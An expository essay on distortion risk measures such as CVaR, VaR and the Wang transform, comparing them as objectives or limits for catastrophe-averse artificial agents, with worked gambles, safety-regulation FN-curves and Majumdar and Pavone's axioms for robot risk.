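# Whether distortion risk measures suit catastrophe-averse artificial agents

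## Distortion risk measures and how an agent would use them

A distortion risk measure scores a gamble by reweighting the probabilities of its possible outcomes so that bad ones count for more, then averaging the outcomes with the new weights. It doesn't change the outcomes themselves, so a loss of 200 counts twice as much as a loss of 100 with the same weight. Actuaries developed several of these measures to price insurance, and finance adopted the best-known one, conditional value-at-risk (the average of the worst cases), to gauge how badly a portfolio might do. Since about 2010, researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards, have also trained agents to maximise these measures.

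An agent that maximises its average payoff will run a small risk of disaster whenever the gain on offer is large enough, and many people would not want a powerful artificial agent to behave like that. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes seems to address this problem directly, but whether it is a good solution depends on exactly how the weights work.

### From probabilities to decision weights

Suppose an agent must pick one of several actions, each with an uncertain payoff X, where higher is better. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. An agent following this rule is indifferent between a certain payoff of 0 and a gamble that wins 1 with 99% probability and loses 99 with 1% probability.

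A distortion risk measure changes the probabilities before averaging over outcomes. It uses an increasing distortion function g from [0,1] to [0,1], with g(0)=0 and g(1)=1, to turn the probability p of the worst outcomes into a decision weight g(p). If g(0.01)=0.1, the worst 1% of cases carry a tenth of the total weight and the other 99% share the rest.

With more than two outcomes the weights come from cumulative probabilities, in the way that *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* (2021) writes out. Put the payoffs in order from worst to best, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The weight on xᵢ is then

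g(p₁+…+pᵢ) − g(p₁+…+pᵢ₋₁),

which is the weight on "xᵢ or worse" less the weight on "worse than xᵢ". Suppose an action loses 100 with probability 0.01, breaks even with probability 0.19 and gains 10 with probability 0.8, and let g(p)=√p. The cumulative probabilities 0.01, 0.2 and 1 become 0.1, 0.447 and 1, so the three outcomes get weights of 0.1, 0.347 and 0.553. The expected value of this action is 7. Its distorted value is −10 + 5.5, or about −4.5, and an agent using these weights would rather do nothing.

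Distortion risk measures distort cumulative probabilities. Distorting each outcome's probability separately would make the value depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. For example, under a square-root distortion, a 1% chance of losing 100 has a weight of √0.01 = 0.1. If one splits it into a 0.5% chance of losing 100 and a 0.5% chance of losing 100.01, the separate weights add up to √0.005 + √0.005 ≈ 0.14, while the cumulative weights still add up to 0.1.

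For a payoff with a continuous range of outcomes the sum becomes an integral over quantiles. Write F⁻¹(u) for the payoff at the edge of the worst fraction u of cases. The distorted value is

V(X) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) g′(u) du.

The slope g′(u) is the weight on the case at rank u, counting from the worst. A jump in g puts a lump of weight on a single quantile. If g is concave, its slope never rises, so a worse case never gets less weight than a better one. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) starts from the weights, derives the same family as the distortion risk measures with concave g, and calls its members spectral risk measures. A distortion objective is an instruction to an agent to choose the action with the highest V(X) for some concave g.

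### The distortions in common use

Setting g(p)=p gives the mean, while setting g(p)=1 for every p above 0 puts all the weight on the worst case with nonzero probability. The useful measures lie between these extremes.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at risk level α, also known in finance as expected shortfall, is the average payoff in the worst fraction α of cases. Its distortion function is g(p)=min(p/α, 1). At α=0.05, each case in the worst twentieth gets twenty times its ordinary weight, and the other cases get none. Lowering α from 1 towards 0 moves the measure from the mean to the worst case.

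Value-at-risk (VaR), an older measure related to CVaR, is the payoff at the edge of the worst fraction α. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) distinguishes VaR, the least we lose in the worst 5% of cases, from expected shortfall (CVaR), the average loss in those cases. The two can differ enormously. Suppose a gamble loses 10 in 9% of cases, loses 20 in a further 1%, and otherwise breaks even. At the 5% level, its VaR is −10 and its CVaR is −12. If the loss of 20 becomes a loss of a million, VaR stays at −10 but CVaR falls to about −200,000. For VaR, g jumps from 0 to 1 at p=α, so it is not concave.

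The power distortion is g(p)=p^r with r below 1, and r=½ gives the square root above. Actuaries call it the proportional hazard transform, and *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) includes it among the objectives a learning agent can use. Unlike CVaR, the power distortion gives every outcome some weight, including the best ones, and has no limit on how much it can multiply a small probability. The square root multiplies a 1% chance by 10 and a one-in-a-million chance by 1,000, whereas CVaR at α=0.05 never multiplies a probability by more than 20.

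The Wang transform is g(p)=Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)+η), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and η ≥ 0 sets the degree of pessimism. Wang (2000) showed in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks* that applying the transform to a normal distribution shifts its mean but leaves the distribution normal with the same standard deviation. A normally distributed payoff with mean μ and standard deviation σ therefore has the value μ − ησ.

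Every spectral risk measure is a blend of CVaRs at different levels. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (van Beesten, 2024) uses this to score each measure from 0 for the plain mean to 1 for the worst case. The score depends on a parameter that sets how much the extreme levels in the blend count. At one setting, the square-root distortion scores 1/3, the same as an average over the worst two thirds of cases, which is mild. At another, it scores 1, the same as the worst case, because its slope at p=0 is infinite. An objective may therefore have no single degree of caution, since its caution depends on how rare the dangers are.

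### A gamble with two outcomes

A small example is enough to compare these objectives. An agent chooses between a gamble that loses L with probability p and otherwise gains G, and a safe alternative worth 0.

The loss is the worst outcome, so it gets weight g(p), and the gain gets what is left:

V = (1−g(p))G − g(p)L.

Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, value a two-outcome lottery in the same way. The agent accepts when V is above 0, that is when (1−g(p))G > g(p)L. Provided that g(p) is below 1, dividing both sides by (1−g(p))L gives the acceptance rule:

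G/L > g(p)/(1−g(p)).

Suppose a gamble loses L with probability p = 0.01 and otherwise gains G. An agent that maximises expected value accepts it only if G/L exceeds 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101. CVaR at α=0.05 gives the loss a weight of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the ratio must exceed 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The square-root distortion gives it a weight of 0.1, so the ratio must exceed 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. If the possible loss is a million, the gain must exceed 10,101, 250,000 and 111,111 respectively. The table adds the other measures and a much rarer loss.

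| Objective | Weight on a 1% loss | G/L needed, p=0.01 | G/L needed, p=0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.000001 |
| CVaR, α=0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.00002 |
| Power, r=½ | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.001 |
| Wang, η=1 | 0.092 | 0.102 | 0.00009 |
| Worst case | 1 | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |
| VaR, α=0.05 | 0 | any gain is enough | any gain is enough |

The ranking of the measures by caution changes between the columns. CVaR at α=0.05 is stricter than the square root for a 1% loss but fifty times laxer for a one-in-a-million loss; the two cross at p=1/400. VaR at the 5% level gives a 1% loss no weight, so the agent would accept the gamble for any gain, however large L is. For any p of 0.05 or more, CVaR has g(p)=1, so no gain is enough, even if L is trivial.

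Many informal accounts describe CVaR as the expected payoff given that the payoff is at or below VaR, which gives the wrong figure here. Only 1% of cases are losses, so the 5% quantile is G and every payoff is at or below it. The conditional expectation is therefore the ordinary mean, and using it would lower the threshold from 0.25 to 0.0101. Acerbi and Tasche give the correct definition, which averages over exactly the worst 5% of cases. These are the 1% that are losses and another 4% that are gains, so the average is (0.01×(−L) + 0.04×G)/0.05, or 0.8G − 0.2L, which matches the formula for V. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but can differ when a single outcome has positive probability, as rare catastrophes in simplified models usually do.

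### Coherence

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. The properties apply to a risk number that is higher when outcomes are worse, which here is ρ(X) = −V(X).

- Monotonicity: if one payoff is at least as good as another in every case, its risk is no higher.
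- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount a to the payoff lowers the risk by exactly a.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two gambles together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Whether an artificial agent has any reason to obey these is a further question. What matters for now is that a distortion measure satisfies all four precisely when g is concave, as Wirch and Hardy (2006), in *Distortion risk measures. Coherence and stochastic dominance*, proved. Acerbi has the same result for weights on quantiles and compresses it into a rule: "a measure is coherent if it assigns bigger weights to worse cases". (A coherent measure is also, equivalently, the worst expected value over some set of probability distributions.)

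Only subadditivity requires the distortion function to be concave. VaR's is not concave, so the risk it assigns to a pair of gambles can exceed the sum of their separate risks. Suppose two independent gambles each lose L with probability 0.04 and otherwise gain G. At the 5% level, the VaR of each is a gain of G. If an agent holds both, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%. Because this exceeds 5%, the VaR of the pair includes a loss.

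A concave g makes an agent cautious when the measure is applied to costs but optimistic when the same formula is applied to rewards, and the two cases are easy to confuse. Much of the literature works with costs, where g acts on the chance that the cost exceeds some level, which is the bad end of the distribution. With rewards, g acts on the good end. Eeckhoudt and Laeven point out that Yaari, the economist whose theory lies behind these measures, worked from the good end, where caution calls for a convex function. Vijayan and Prashanth (2021), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*, train agents to maximise a measure of total reward in which g acts on the chance of exceeding a level, but the functions they list are concave, for instance 1−(1−s)². In the two-outcome gamble with p=0.01, this function puts 0.9999 on the gain and 0.0001 on the loss, a hundredth of the loss's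 real probability. The training method works for any smooth g, but an agent with that objective would be bolder than one that maximises expected value. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by defining the measure for costs and flipping the sign twice for rewards, ρ⁺(Z) = −ρ(−Z).

### Where the idea comes from

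The decision theory behind these measures predates their use in finance. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, an agent uses the true probabilities but values money with a curved utility function, so that each extra unit is worth a little less than the last. The same curve then has to express both the agent's dislike of uncertainty and the declining value of money. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, thought that the two should be represented separately. Losing a sheep hurts a poor farmer more than a rich one because of the difference in their wealth, however either of them feels about gambling.

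Yaari's theory reverses how expected utility treats payoffs and probabilities. Payoffs enter linearly and the curve g transforms the probabilities, so g alone determines the agent's attitude to risk. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) contrasts expected utility, which magnifies the effects of bad outcomes, with Yaari's theory, in which a cautious agent overstates their probability.

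Yaari's theory differs from expected utility in one axiom. Expected utility requires that an agent which prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. Yaari replaced this with a parallel condition on mixtures of payments. EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, part of an online handbook of economics, explains that two gambles are mixed by averaging their payoffs quantile by quantile, the worst of one with the worst of the other and so on up. An agent that prefers A to B must then prefer the averaged A-and-C to the averaged B-and-C. Together with four less contentious axioms (the agent cares only about the distribution of payoffs, ranks all gambles consistently, has no sudden jumps in preference and prefers more to less), this condition implies that the agent's choices follow a distortion value for some g. The axioms don't require the agent to be cautious.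 Eeckhoudt and Laeven note that it dislikes every mean-preserving spread, meaning every change that moves probability outwards without changing the average, if and only if g is concave.

Rank-dependent utility combines distorted probabilities with a curved utility function. It reduces to expected utility when the distortion function is g(p) = p, and to Yaari's theory when the utility function is linear.

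### An objective or a limit

A designer can use the same measure as the objective that the agent maximises, or as a limit on an agent that maximises something else, usually expected reward. In the second case, the agent must keep the measured risk at or below a budget B. Yaari's theory is about objectives, since it ranks every gamble against every other. Banking supervision uses risk measures as limits, and Acerbi and Tasche argue for subadditivity partly because a regulator who sets capital for each branch of a bank wants the total to cover the whole bank.

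Machine learning researchers use distortion risk measures in objectives and in constraints, sometimes together. Queeney and Benosman train simulated control agents to maximise a distorted value of reward while keeping a distorted value of cost within a budget, using the same distortion measure for both. They apply the distortion to uncertainty about how the environment behaves and take a plain average over chance within the environment.

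An agent that maximises CVaR and one that maximises expected value under a CVaR limit can choose differently in the two-outcome gamble. Suppose the gamble loses L = 1,000,000 with probability p = 0.01 and otherwise gains G = 20,000. Its expected value is 9,800, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 16,000 − 200,000 = −184,000. The first agent refuses because the CVaR is negative. The second accepts if the limit B is 200,000 and refuses if B is 100,000. If both amounts are divided by a hundred, the first agent still refuses because G/L has not changed, but the second now accepts under the limit of 100,000 because the measured risk is only 1,840.

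An agent that stays within its risk budget has no reason to reduce risk further. Under a limit of 100,000, it would choose a plan with a measured risk of 99,000 over one with no risk if the risky plan's expected value were a single unit higher. An agent with a CVaR objective would choose the risky plan only if its average over the worst twentieth of outcomes were better. Someone also has to set the limit in the units of the payoff by deciding how large a tail loss is tolerable, whereas a distortion objective requires only the shape of g.

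## What it means for an agent to be averse to catastrophe

A designer might give an agent a pessimistic objective, or a limit on its tail risk, to help it avoid catastrophes. But an agent can be averse to catastrophe in one sense and reckless in another. Five senses matter here, and each is a test that an agent passes or fails by its choices.

1. Spread. Of two options with the same expected loss, the agent prefers many small losses to one huge one.
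2. Stakes. The agent accepts certain odds at small stakes but refuses the same odds at large stakes.
3. Limited compensation. Above some chance of catastrophe, no gain is large enough to make the agent accept.
4. Responsiveness. Any cut in the chance of catastrophe counts in an option's favour, whatever the chance was to begin with.
5. Usefulness. A negligible chance of catastrophe does not stop the agent from doing ordinary work.

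### Five gambles and six rules

Suppose that losing 1,000,000 units of payoff is a catastrophe and an ordinary task is worth 10. One choice for each test is then enough to distinguish the tests.

- Spread: a certain loss of 100, or a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000. The expected loss is 100 either way.
- Stakes: a gamble that loses L with probability 1% and otherwise gains L/20, offered first with L = 100 and then with L = 1,000,000.
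- Limited compensation: an even chance of catastrophe, with a prize of any size if it doesn't happen.
- Responsiveness: two plans that are alike except that one has a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other 9%.
- Usefulness: an ordinary task with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, or doing nothing.

The table shows how agents following six simple decision rules perform. The "ceiling" agent rejects any action whose chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000 and maximises expected payoff among the rest. The "catastrophe first" agent minimises the chance of catastrophe and uses expected payoff only to break ties. The "capped gains" agent counts losses in full but treats any gain above 1,000 as 1,000. The "squared losses" agent counts gains in full but treats a loss of x as a loss of x + x²/1,000.

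| Rule | Spread | Stakes | Limited compensation | Responsiveness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Ceiling | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Catastrophe first | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Capped gains | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Squared losses | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The capped-gains agent fails only the spread test. It accepts the 1% gamble when L is 100, because a likely gain of 5 outweighs an expected loss of 1. When L is a million, it refuses, because the gain of 50,000 counts as only 1,000 against an expected loss of 10,000. No prize would make it accept an even chance of catastrophe. Yet it is indifferent between losing 100 for certain and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing a million. An agent can therefore refuse some catastrophic gambles whatever the prize and still be indifferent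 to how a given expected loss is spread.

The squared-losses agent has the opposite weakness. It treats the certain loss of 100 as a loss of 110 and the small chance of catastrophe as a loss of about 100,000, so it cares strongly about spread. But it would accept an even chance of catastrophe for a prize of 1.1 billion. The agent that puts catastrophe first refuses the ordinary task, and if doing nothing also carried some risk, it would devote all its effort to reducing that risk.

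No positively homogeneous objective can pass the stakes test, because multiplying every outcome by the same positive number never changes how such an objective ranks the options.

### Limited compensation against usefulness

A single rule that squares losses and caps gains would pass all five tests for these gambles. The designer must still decide how strict to make the rule, which is difficult because stricter limits on compensation reduce usefulness.

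Suppose an agent accepts no prize if the chance of catastrophe is above some level p*. For the agent to do ordinary work, p* must be higher than the risk that work carries. If the agent weighs gains against losses, p* usually has to be much higher. Let K be the cap on gains, v the value of an ordinary task and D the size of the loss the agent assigns to a catastrophe. When probabilities are small, the agent refuses every prize once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about K/D, and refuses ordinary work once it exceeds about v/D. With K = 1,000, v = 10 and D = 1,000,000, these thresholds are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

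A designer may find 1 in 1,000 far too lax and want the agent to accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, whatever the prize. Raising D to a billion achieves this, but the agent then refuses any ordinary task with a risk above 1 in 100 million. A hundred tasks that each carry a risk of 1 in 100 million together reach the designer's limit, so it matters whether that limit applies to each task or to everything the agent does.

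A ceiling on the chance of catastrophe lets an agent continue ordinary work right up to the limit, but the agent's choices change abruptly there. With a ceiling of 1 in 1,000, it would take a 1 in 1,001 risk for a modest gain but refuse a 1 in 999 risk for any gain. Few estimates of a catastrophe's probability are anywhere near precise enough to distinguish between these two risks.

Safety regulators make the jump less abrupt with a middle band. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written by Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites with major accident hazards, requires operators to reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost". For a broadly acceptable risk, following established good practice is enough. In between, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), with effort in proportion to the risk. The top band resembles limited compensation,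 and the bottom band is a version of usefulness.

An agent can also pass the responsiveness test yet sacrifice almost nothing for safety. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, showed that maximising expected utility limits the share of utility that one may sacrifice to make a catastrophe less likely, and that this limit shrinks in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. Suppose life goes on with utility U unless a catastrophe of probability p reduces it to zero. Expected utility is then (1−p)U. Removing the risk adds pU, which justifies sacrificing at most a fraction p of U. For a 1-in-10,000 catastrophe, that is a hundredth of one percent. The limit depends on utility never falling below zero, and a catastrophe with a large negative utility would justify a larger sacrifice.

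### One large accident or many small ones

Economists and engineers have argued since the 1960s about whether public policy should be averse to catastrophe. They nearly always define this aversion by the spread test, with deaths as the loss. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a review of this literature, defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for a mean-preserving contraction in the number of deaths, the reverse of a mean-preserving spread.

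Whether catastrophe aversion is sensible seems to vary from case to case. The US President and Vice President do not fly together. If each flight independently crashes with probability p, the expected number of deaths is 2p however they travel, but flying separately cuts the chance of losing both from p to p². The economist Thomas Schelling gave the opposite advice in 1968 for a family of four choosing among four aircraft, one of which they know is defective. Each member has a one-in-four chance of dying either way. If they split up, exactly one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that nobody dies, and if they all die, nobody is left to grieve. Since the expected number of deaths is the same whether people travel together or separately, the decision depends on the continuity of government in the first example and the survivors'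 grief in the second.

Spreading deaths out can also conflict with treating people fairly. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that a planner who prefers to balance risks evenly between individuals must be risk-prone about the total number of deaths, and so cannot be averse to catastrophe. Two people are enough to see why. Let them face independent chances q₁ and q₂ of dying, and let u(k) be the value of an outcome with k deaths. The expected value is

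u(0) + (q₁+q₂)[u(1)−u(0)] + q₁q₂[u(2)−2u(1)+u(0)].

When the expected number of deaths, q₁+q₂, is fixed, the product q₁q₂ is largest if the two risks are equal. With a 10% risk each, both people die in 1% of cases, whereas if one bears a 20% risk and the other none, they never both die. A planner who favours equal risks must therefore prefer a larger q₁q₂, so the last bracket must be positive, meaning the second death counts for less than the first. Catastrophe aversion requires the bracket to be negative.

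Keeney's proof assumes that individual risks are independent. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the result still holds without independence if moving risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one does not make their fates less correlated. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, split equity into six axioms for a society of two people and worked out which combinations of them are compatible.

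Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, asked 118 people whether a group of 100 should lose one unidentified member for certain or have each member face an independent 1% risk of death, which brings a 26% chance of two or more deaths. A catastrophe-averse planner would choose the certain loss, and 100 of the respondents did. But when Keller and Sarin later put the same choice to 53 people, 42 preferred the gamble.

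Most of the other evidence goes against catastrophe aversion too. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from surveys about risks to life. In 13, respondents accepted or preferred the more catastrophic option. In three they were averse to it, and the other three results were mixed. When Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground, 20% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

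These surveys are weak evidence about how an agent should behave. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. The answers also depended heavily on wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 78% gambled when the options were described in terms of deaths, but 72% took the certain option when the same outcomes were described as lives saved. One explanation Rheinberger and Treich discuss is that people become numb to large numbers, so 1,000 deaths feel less than ten times as bad as 100. If so, the answers reflect a limitation that designers would not want to copy.

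*Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* (Bommier and Zuber, 2008) proposed a formula that a catastrophe-averse planner could use. If each survivor counts as 1 and each death as 0, an outcome with k survivors has the value (1−(1−ε)ᵏ)/ε, where ε, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of aversion. With ε = 0.2, the first survivor adds 1, the second 0.8 and the third 0.64. Suppose a coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die. The expected value is half of 1.8, or 0.9. If the coin instead decides which one of them dies, the value is 1, so the planner prefers the toss that leaves exactly one survivor.

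This example also illustrates an objection to catastrophe aversion, based on the view that a life lost counts the same in one large accident as in many small ones. Raise the chance that both people live from 50% to 55%. Each of them now prefers this gamble to letting a coin decide which one dies, because the gamble gives both a better chance of survival. But the planner values the gamble at only 0.99 and still chooses to have one of them die. Such a policy will sometimes cause more deaths on average in order to stop people dying together. Rheinberger and Treich accept that catastrophe-averse policies can violate the Pareto principle, which says that a change everyone prefers is an improvement. Standard cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem by multiplying the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum per life, so it makes no difference whether people die together or separately.

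The usual reply is that a disaster's harm grows faster than its death toll. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he argues that losing two thirds of the US population would harm society much more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. Courts, insurers and much else that the survivors depend on might collapse.

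This seems right, but it is an argument about how bad large disasters are, and someone who is neutral about spread can accept it. If the extra harm is included in the payoff, a rule that counts losses in full will give the larger disaster its proper weight. Test 1 is controversial only in requiring an agent to dislike spread even after it has counted all the consequences. Rheinberger and Treich conclude that it is unclear whether society should be catastrophe-averse in their sense. Their doubt does not apply to the other four tests, all of which the capped-gains agent passes while being neutral about spread.

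### Limits on frequency and fatalities

Regulators had to set limits without waiting for this argument to finish. Many of them use an FN-curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill at least n people against n, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A hazardous site is tolerable if its curve stays below a criterion line of the form

F(n) ≤ C/n^α.

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, explains that a line with α = 1 is risk-neutral, since ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. The Dutch criterion for industrial sites had C = 0.001 per year and α = 2. It tolerated accidents with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, those with 100 or more once in 10 million years, and those with 1,000 or more once in a billion years. A site whose only possible accident kills ten people could therefore cause 0.0001 deaths a year on average,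 while one whose only accident kills 1,000 could cause a hundredth of that. (√F × n is constant along this line, so the square-root distortion gives every accident on it the same weighted loss.)

Momal, in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, traces the idea to a diagram that Farmer drew in the early days of nuclear safety engineering. Regulators have often justified it by saying that the public dreads large accidents more than many small ones, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did in 1975, but most of the surveys above found the opposite. Dutch policy did not apply the idea consistently. Jongejan observes in his thesis *How safe is safe enough?* (2008) that cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defences counted deaths linearly.

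The criterion was always an orientation value that local authorities could depart from, not a hard legal limit, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing by the Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, a Dutch network of safety experts. It also reports that an evaluation found FN-curves did not match how officials and citizens thought about risk. The Dutch Environment Act, in force since 1 January 2024, instead uses "attention areas" around a site, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The 2020 plans excluded accidents expected less than once in a billion years when drawing these areas, a cut-off similar in spirit to the usefulness test. The Act does not require a calculated FN-curve, as NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains, but authorities must still consider group risk. The province of Zuid-Holland,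 which includes Rotterdam, drew up rules with its own orientation value.

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) objects to criterion lines of any slope because the verdict on a site depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. Suppose the line is F = 1/n. Site A has an accident that kills ten people once every ten years. Site B has accidents just as often, but one in ten of them kills 100 people instead of ten. Both curves just touch the line, so both sites are exactly tolerable, even though A kills one person a year on average and B kills 1.9. Making B as safe as A would save 0.9 lives a year without changing the verdict on B. A regulator who used only the line would therefore fail the responsiveness test.

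Their more serious objection is that the verdicts are inconsistent. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example with two systems, each under the line 1/n. The first kills ten people with a frequency of 0.1 a year and the second kills 100 with a frequency of 0.01, so each uses its full allowance. A regulator who assesses them as one system should double the allowance to 2/n. Accidents with at least ten deaths now have a frequency of 0.11 against an allowance of 0.2, and those with at least 100 deaths have 0.01 against 0.02. The pair uses at most 55% of its allowance, although neither system has changed. If the regulator kept the original line, the pair would fail, with 0.11 against 0.1. The verdict therefore depends on where someone draws the boundary of the system.

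Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility. They give each accident a harm score that depends on the number of deaths, multiply it by the accident's frequency and add up the results. A regulator can still be averse to catastrophe, because the score may rise faster than the number of deaths. If the score is the square of the number of deaths, the two systems have expected disutilities of 0.1 × 10² = 10 and 0.01 × 100² = 100, which add up to 110 however the systems are grouped.

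Criterion lines have been called incoherent, but not in Artzner and colleagues' sense of the word. If two risks together use less of the limit than the sum of what each uses alone, they satisfy subadditivity, which Artzner and colleagues require. Concave distortion measures can behave the same way. Under the square-root distortion, a 1% chance of losing 100 has a risk of 10, but two such independent chances together have a risk of about 15, not 20. This makes sense for a bank, because a profit in one branch can cover a loss in another. It is harder to defend when the losses are deaths, since an explosion at one plant is no less harmful because another plant had a quiet year.

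## The case for giving agents distortion objectives

The main argument that robots should use distortion risk measures starts by expressing every cost in money, for which subadditivity makes more sense than it does for deaths. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) proposed these measures in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* because they were dissatisfied with the two rules that roboticists use most. A robot that minimises its average cost may run a serious risk of disaster, and few passengers would board a car that only avoids crashing on average. A robot that plans for the worst case may do nothing at all, since a car that must never crash would never drive. Designers can also make a robot more cautious by inflating the cost of bad outcomes, which amounts to giving it a curved utility function, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that doing this carelessly can make the robot behave irrationally.

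*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap with a rescue robot that must cross rubble. If the robot plans for the worst case, it may find no acceptable path, and if it plans for the average, it may get stuck and fail its mission. The survey recommends measures of tail risk such as CVaR, which fall between these two approaches. But so do many other rules, including expected utility with a moderately curved utility function, so singling out distortion measures takes a further argument, which Majumdar and Pavone base on a set of axioms.

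### A deposit for every robot

They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that decides whether a robot is safe to operate. Before the robot starts work, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that he can pay for crashes, repairs and other costs. An agency that is neutral about risk would ask for the expected cost, and a very cautious one for the largest possible cost. The argument has four steps:

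1. Every cost has a price in money.
2. The risk of an action, ρ(X), is the deposit that a sensible agency would demand for it.
3. Sensible deposits satisfy six axioms.
4. Only distortion measures with concave g satisfy all six, so a robot should use one of them to assess its own risks.

Four of the axioms define coherent risk measures: monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity by arguing that multiplying every cost by the same number only changes the units.

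The other two axioms are new here. Law invariance requires equal deposits for robots with the same probability distribution of costs. Comonotone additivity applies to two robots whose costs always rise and fall together. Because one robot's low costs can't offset the other's high costs, the deposit for the pair must equal the sum of their separate deposits.

Suppose two robots each have a 5% chance of doing 100 worth of damage, and an agency sets deposits equal to CVaR at α = 0.05, the average damage in the worst 5% of cases. Each robot alone needs a deposit of 100. If they fail independently, both fail in 0.25% of cases and exactly one fails in 9.5%. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 0.25% with damage of 200 and another 4.75% with damage of 100, so the pair needs a deposit of 105. If a fault in shared software always makes them fail together, the pair needs 200.

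The fourth step is a theorem from mathematical finance that the measures satisfying all six axioms are exactly the blends of CVaRs at different levels. For example, an equal blend of the mean and CVaR at α = 0.05 gives a 1% chance of loss a weight of 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.105. Majumdar and Pavone hope that roboticists will converge on measures of this kind, as bankers did. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

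The deposit is a reasonable model for damage that money can repair, but a worse one for catastrophes. If a robot has a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000, CVaR at α = 0.05 sets its deposit at 200,000, which leaves 800,000 unpaid if the loss happens. Pooling helps if failures are independent, since a thousand such robots would deposit 200 million against expected claims of 10 million. But if a common fault makes them all fail at once, the claims come to a billion and the deposits still total 200 million. No deposit covers the loss of a large number of lives, so the first step of the argument is in doubt.

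### Two rules that break the axioms

Majumdar and Pavone support the axioms with two examples of what happens without them. In the first, a robot must choose between two controllers, the programs that steer it. Four disturbances are equally likely, and the payoffs (costs with the sign reversed) are as follows.

| | Controller 1 | Controller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Disturbance 2 | −2 | −2 |
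| Disturbance 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Disturbance 4 | −4 | −4 |
| Mean | −2.5 | −2.75 |
| Variance | 1.25 | 0.6875 |
| Mean minus variance | −3.75 | −3.4375 |

Controller 1 does better under the first disturbance and equally well under the others. A robot that maximises the mean minus the variance, a common objective in robotics, nevertheless picks controller 2, because spoiling the best outcome makes the payoffs less spread out. This violates monotonicity. (Majumdar and Pavone list law invariance as the only axiom that this objective satisfies, but it is translation invariant too, since adding a sure amount leaves the variance unchanged.)

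The second example is about VaR.

| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.4 | −1 | −1 |
| Probability 0.4 | −2 | −1.99 |
| Probability 0.2 | −3 | −10,000,000,000 |
| VaR, α = 0.3 | −2 | −1.99 |
| CVaR, α = 0.3 | −2.67 | about −6.7 billion |

A robot that maximises VaR at the 30% level accepts a one-in-five chance of losing ten billion to save 0.01, whereas one that maximises CVaR at the same level sensibly refuses that risk.

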